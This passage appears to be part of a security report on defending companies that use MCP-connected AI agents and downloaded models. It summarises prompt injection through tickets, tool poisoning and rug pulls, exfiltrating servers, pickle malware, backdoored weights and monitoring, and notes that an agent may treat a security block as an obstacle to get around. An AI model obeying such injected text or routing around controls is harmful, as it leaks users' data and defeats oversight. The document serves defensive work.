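According to Errico and colleagues, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications don't sandbox local MCP servers by default, so the company would have to set up sandboxing itself. Containers on each laptop respond quickly, but containers on a central machine are easier to manage, update and monitor. A server that edits a programmer's files needs access to some of them, and a careless administrator may give it access to the whole disk. Errico and colleagues, who work for security and compliance vendors, did not measure how much protection sandboxing gives or its cost.

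### Limits on outgoing traffic

To keep stolen data from getting out, the NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy (an intermediary program) that allows only listed addresses and types of request. It also suggests using software that scans outgoing data for sensitive content.

A list of permitted addresses would have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending credentials to an address that imitated LiteLLM's. It would not have stopped the GitHub demonstration, in which the agent published private material on GitHub, or postmark-mcp, which sent copies of emails through Postmark's normal service. A company whose agents use both services has to permit their addresses.

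Errico and colleagues use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads text from outsiders and can communicate externally. A company can prevent many thefts by removing one of the three. The example company's coding agent has all three, but the company could use one agent to read customers' tickets, without access to mail or private code, and another to program, without access to tickets. A programmer would then have to carry information between them, and copying a ticket's text without reading it would bring the danger back.

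### Human approval

Human approval can fail when people see too many prompts and stop examining them, which Jamshidi and colleagues call consent fatigue.

A filter can reduce the number of requests people must review by referring only doubtful cases to them. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested their own filter, CASCADE, which allows, blocks or refers each text. One configuration referred 68.5% of the test texts to a person, but the published rates imply that about 70% of the texts were attacks. It referred about 10% of the harmless texts and blocked 1.5%. At that rate, a team whose agents make 1,000 harmless requests a day would have to review about 100 of them, which is still enough to make people careless.

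The example company could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing a new outside address, publishing code or deleting data. The approval prompt would have to show the full address and contents.

### Gateways that detect changed tools

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. A gateway, a program between clients and servers, can do so. It saves a hash of each tool's name, description and input format when the company approves the tool. Each time a server sends its tool list, the gateway computes the hashes again and withholds any tool that doesn't match.

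Comparing hashes of tool definitions would catch a rug pull like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration. But an attacker can also change the code behind a tool without changing its description, and then the hashes still match. A gateway that compares only definitions can't detect poisoned results either.

False alarms are the main drawback. Dubey, who runs a web agency that depends on MCP servers, notes in *MCP Servers Change Under You* (2026) that descriptions and input formats also change in ordinary use. Errico and colleagues suggest that the gateway notify both the user and an administrator when it blocks a new tool, so that the agent's task doesn't fail without explanation.

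Jamshidi and colleagues tested a related method, in which the company accepts a tool description only if it has a valid signature. This raised the share of tool poisoning attacks blocked from 41.2% to 47.0%. The gain is small because a signature doesn't show whether the original description was harmful. Signing is better suited to rug pulls, since a signature can reveal later changes to the description.

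The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are limited and "still maturing", and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. A gateway that stores every server's credentials is also a valuable target for attackers.

### Private registries

A private registry is a company's own catalogue of approved servers. In the version that Errico and colleagues propose, reviewers check each server's code, dependencies, licence and handling of data, then approve one exact version. Users can't install anything from public sites, and every update goes through the same review. This protects against imitation packages and unreviewed updates, but not against an attack the reviewers miss.

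Public marketplaces are a poor substitute for this review. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without reviewing it. Curated public catalogues offer some protection. Docker's catalogue ties each local server to one exact state of its source code and labels servers as official or community-made. Fixing the source code in this way prevents unnoticed changes to the server's own code, but someone still has to decide whether that code is safe.

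Bishop Fox, a security testing company, recommends reviewing a server again before every version change, because a good record doesn't guarantee a safe update. Its example is postmark-mcp, whose first 15 versions worked properly before an unsafe one was released. A company that can't afford the skilled staff for these reviews might use fewer servers and update them less often, apart from security fixes.

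### Filters for tool poisoning

Researchers have tested filters more than most other defences for MCP. The figures below come from Jamshidi and colleagues and from a survey by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş.

| Filter | How it works | Protection in its own test | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPShield | A language model checks a server at three stages of use | Protection rate of 95.3%, compared with 10.1% without it | 2.4% to 29.4%, depending on the model |
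| MINDGUARD | Analyses which parts of the input influence the model's tool call | Caught 91.2% of attacks at a strict setting | 0.9% |
| The full set from Jamshidi and colleagues | Signed descriptions, a second model that reviews them, and fixed rules | Blocked 72.2% of attacks, compared with 41.2% without it | 21.6% |

These results can't be used to rank the filters, because each team built or chose its own test. They do show that the rate of false alarms varies widely. A company with 20 harmless servers could expect MCPShield to deny about six with the worst model tested, and probably none or one with the best.

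Jamshidi and colleagues also report that their full set of defences reduced successful tasks from 93.5% to 78.4%. In their comparison, this share and the share of harmless cases blocked always add up to 100%, so the two figures measure the same effect. The defences added roughly 1.7 seconds to each request and still let through unsafe calls in 15% of trials. An attacker who can adjust the wording may get more of them through. When the researchers optimized their prompts against the models, the share of poisoned calls blocked fell from 60% to 45% for GPT-5.3, with similar relative drops for the other two models.

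The design of a test can make a filter look more effective than it is. In CASCADE's test, 65.6% of the texts were in one of five fixed templates, and the template alone showed whether a text was an attack. Putting the same texts into templates raised detection from 86% to 98% and cut false alarms from 21.2% to 3.2%. Real attackers don't use these templates, so the 86% detection rate is probably closer to what a company would get.

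MINDGUARD needs access to a model's internal calculations, which the example company has because it runs its own model. But MINDGUARD's false alarm rate reaches 38.9% at its most permissive setting, so the company would have to tune it on its own traffic.

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of an MCP system should stop each kind of attack. It finds that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain. Even a perfect filter for tool descriptions would not have prevented the theft by postmark-mcp.

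### The NSA's other recommendations

The NSA's guidance covers far more than proxies and sandboxes, but it doesn't measure how well any of its recommendations work. It advises companies to choose actively maintained servers, use local servers for private data where possible, and separate tools by the sensitivity of the data they use. For example, a weather tool should not share an environment with health records. The guidance also recommends that servers check that every input has the expected form and size, and that companies treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it to another tool.

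The NSA also recommends signing individual MCP messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter a message or resend an old one. These measures don't stop a misled agent, which would sign the harmful request itself.

For detection, companies should record each tool call with its exact inputs and the identity behind it, keep an inventory of MCP software and its versions, and regularly scan their networks for unauthorized servers. A network scan would miss local servers such as the volunteer's email server, so the company would also have to search the laptops' settings.

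### Safer model files and restricted loading

A company can avoid most malware in model files by accepting only safetensors files and refusing custom loading code, but it still has to check the rest of the download. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that also included a pickle file of training settings. The company doesn't need that file to run the model and can delete it without opening it.

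Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for models that exist only as pickle files. It analyses the source code of the library that made the model to identify which functions a genuine model could need, and blocks all others while loading the file. If a harmless-looking part of the model refers to something unexpected, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and raises an error only when the program tries to use it.

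In the researchers' test, PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked every malicious model, but PickleBall loaded more of the harmless ones (79.8% versus 62.3%). Most of PickleBall's failures to load harmless models came from two image-recognition libraries with inconsistent names for their parts. Without those libraries, it loaded 182 of 189 harmless models, or 96%.

The protection adds little delay. Preparing the rules for a library took a median of 14 seconds, and models took 2.6% longer to load on average. A harmless model that won't load is a bigger problem, because an engineer under pressure may turn the protection off. An attacker might also build something harmful out of permitted functions. The researchers know of no such attack, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

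Neither restricted loading nor a runtime test like ModelShield's protects a company from a backdoor in the weights.

### What a signature proves

Signing a model takes several steps, and each depends on something the signature can't check.

1. The publisher creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
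3. The publisher uses the private key to sign the list.
4. The company obtains the public key from a source it trusts, ideally not the page that offers the model.
5. The company uses that key to check the signature, then computes the hashes of its own files and compares them with the list.

If everything matches, the company has the same files that someone with the private key signed. Any later change by a repackager or an intruder at the model hub would have caused a mismatch. The check is quick and doesn't require judging the model's behaviour.

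The signature does not prove that the files were safe when the publisher signed them. A publisher can sign a model that already contains a backdoor, either deliberately or because an outsider poisoned the training data without the publisher knowing. The hashes would match in both cases because nobody changed the model after it was signed.

An attacker can also take over the system that signs releases, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Patch Day Alert, a security blog, describes a similar attack on the TanStack project, whose release system published 84 malicious package versions with valid provenance records. The records correctly identified the system that built the packages, but an attacker had inserted malicious code into the build. If the publisher leaves the chat template off the signed list, someone can alter the template without invalidating the signature.

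Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares the difficulty of checking an open-weight model to a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. Thompson imagined a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly added a backdoor to its output. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code, because the compiler had added it. Similarly, a company that has only a model's weights cannot see the data and methods used to train it. As of July 2026, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine how developers train their models.

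Signing is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of people a company has to trust. This is one reason Microsoft and NVIDIA advise establishing provenance before testing behaviour. If the example company started from the developer's signed release, it would not have to trust the fine-tuner or the repackager, but it would lose the fine-tuner's improvements and might have to do that training itself.

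### Inventories of models

An inventory records which models a company runs, where each came from, who altered it and which products contain it. It should also include each model's file hashes and the versions of the template and inference server. If a hub removes a malicious model, the company can then check the inventory for it instead of asking every engineer.

An inventory doesn't block attacks, and it can miss a model inside another product, such as the Moonshot model in Composer 2. *MCP04:2025*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends that companies require signed statements from their suppliers. A supplier can still leave something out, but a contract would give the customer grounds to complain.

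The company should also keep a copy of each model it retires, in case an investigator later needs to test it for a backdoor.

### Monitoring tool calls

Monitoring can catch harm from any source, because the monitor checks what the agent is about to do. It worked well in the SilentCall test, though only against one conspicuous kind of theft.

Errico and colleagues suggest learning which tools each role normally uses, in what order and at what hours, then raising an alarm when an agent departs from that pattern. This could catch a coding agent that suddenly reads hundreds of emails, but it might miss an attacker who steals one key during normal hours.

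Full logs are useful after an attack, but they can contain passwords and customers' data. Errico and colleagues recommend hiding these details before storage and making the records tamper-evident, so that an intruder can't delete evidence unnoticed. Long-term storage can also become expensive. An alert sent at night helps little if nobody reads it until the next day.

### One failure at a time at the example company

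Suppose the example company adopts these defences and then one thing goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | What contains it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks a library that the repository server uses | Frozen dependencies | A badly timed update installs it |
| The email server's author adds code that steals files | A sandbox | The server misuses the mailbox |
| A ticket persuades the agent to publish private code | A token for one repository | The agent publishes code from that repository |
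| Malware copies a cloud key | A key that expires within hours | The thief uses it before then |
| The agent tries to send a password to an unknown website | A list of permitted addresses | The agent sends it by email |
| The agent addresses a customer's report to a stranger | Human approval | A tired programmer approves it |
| The ticket vendor adds harmful instructions to a tool description | A gateway that compares definitions | The vendor changes the tool's code instead |
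| A downloaded model contains malware | Safe formats or restricted loading | A backdoor in the weights remains |
| An intruder at the hub replaces the model | A signature check | The original model has a backdoor of its own |
| The model's backdoor writes a command that uploads credentials | A command monitor | The backdoor puts a flaw in requested code |

The right-hand column shows why one defence is rarely enough. If the proxy blocks unknown websites and the agent emails a password instead, requiring approval for outside recipients may stop the email. Two approval prompts to the same tired programmer would add much less protection, because both could fail for the same reason.

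The company's cheapest improvements are probably a separate token for each task and a sandbox around the volunteer's email server. Both limit the damage even if nobody detects the attack, whereas a filter or monitor has to detect it first.

### The objection about convenience

Security controls can reduce much of the time companies save by using agents. Errico and colleagues cite organizations that reported saving 50–70% of the time spent on routine tasks after adopting MCP. Part of that saving is lost if a programmer has to wait a week for approval of a new server, or if a filter blocks every fifth legitimate request. The programmer may also connect the server without telling anyone, leaving the company with less control than before.

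Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* argues that a company doesn't have to review every server, because most teams will vet the twenty they use, though not a thousand. It also argues that running untrusted code where it can't hurt the machine works better than asking users to read it. Archestra has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sensible. Frozen code, sandboxes, narrowly scoped tokens and limits on outgoing traffic work in the background once set up, and programmers mostly notice them when an agent tries something outside its usual work.

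The reply is weaker for people who experiment with new servers every day. They could try new servers in a temporary sandbox with invented data and no real credentials, and ask for a review only when they want to connect one to company systems. Some inconvenience is unavoidable. An agent that finds a way around every obstacle is useful, but Errico and colleagues warn that it may treat a security block as another obstacle, so the controls have to sit outside the model, where the agent can't change them.

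### The evidence for each defence

"Recommended only" in this table means that the organizations named recommend a defence without having measured it. Others may have tested it.

| Defence | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a server and its dependencies | Measured in use | Corelight's five servers kept the same packages over 457 starts |
| Waiting one to two weeks before updates | Recommended only | Woodruff estimates that it avoids 80–90% of attacks through malicious packages |
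| Narrow permissions | Tested in a laboratory | Unsafe calls fell from 36% to 31% in one tool-poisoning test |
| Short-lived tokens | Recommended only | The NSA criticizes MCP for not requiring tokens to expire |
| Sandboxing | Recommended only | NSA, OWASP, Errico and colleagues |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Recommended only | NSA, Errico and colleagues |
| Human approval | Tested in a laboratory | Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read every request carefully |
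| Gateways that detect changed tools | Recommended only | Jamshidi and colleagues tested signed descriptions, a related method |
| Private registries | Recommended only | Bishop Fox, Errico and colleagues |
| Filters for tool poisoning | Tested in a laboratory | Protection and false alarms vary widely between tests |
| Safe file formats | Tested in a laboratory | Independent auditors examined safetensors |
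| Restricted loading | Tested in a laboratory | PickleBall blocked 84 of 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones |
| Running models in isolation to find malware | Measured in use | ModelShield found 41 harmful models on Hugging Face but missed 37 of 84 in a separate test |
| Model signing | Tested in a laboratory | A signature check rejected the altered model in the BadEngram study |
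| Model inventories | Recommended only | The House chairmen propose a list of the models inside each product |
| Monitoring tool calls | Tested in a laboratory | The SilentCall monitor caught every hidden upload of one kind |
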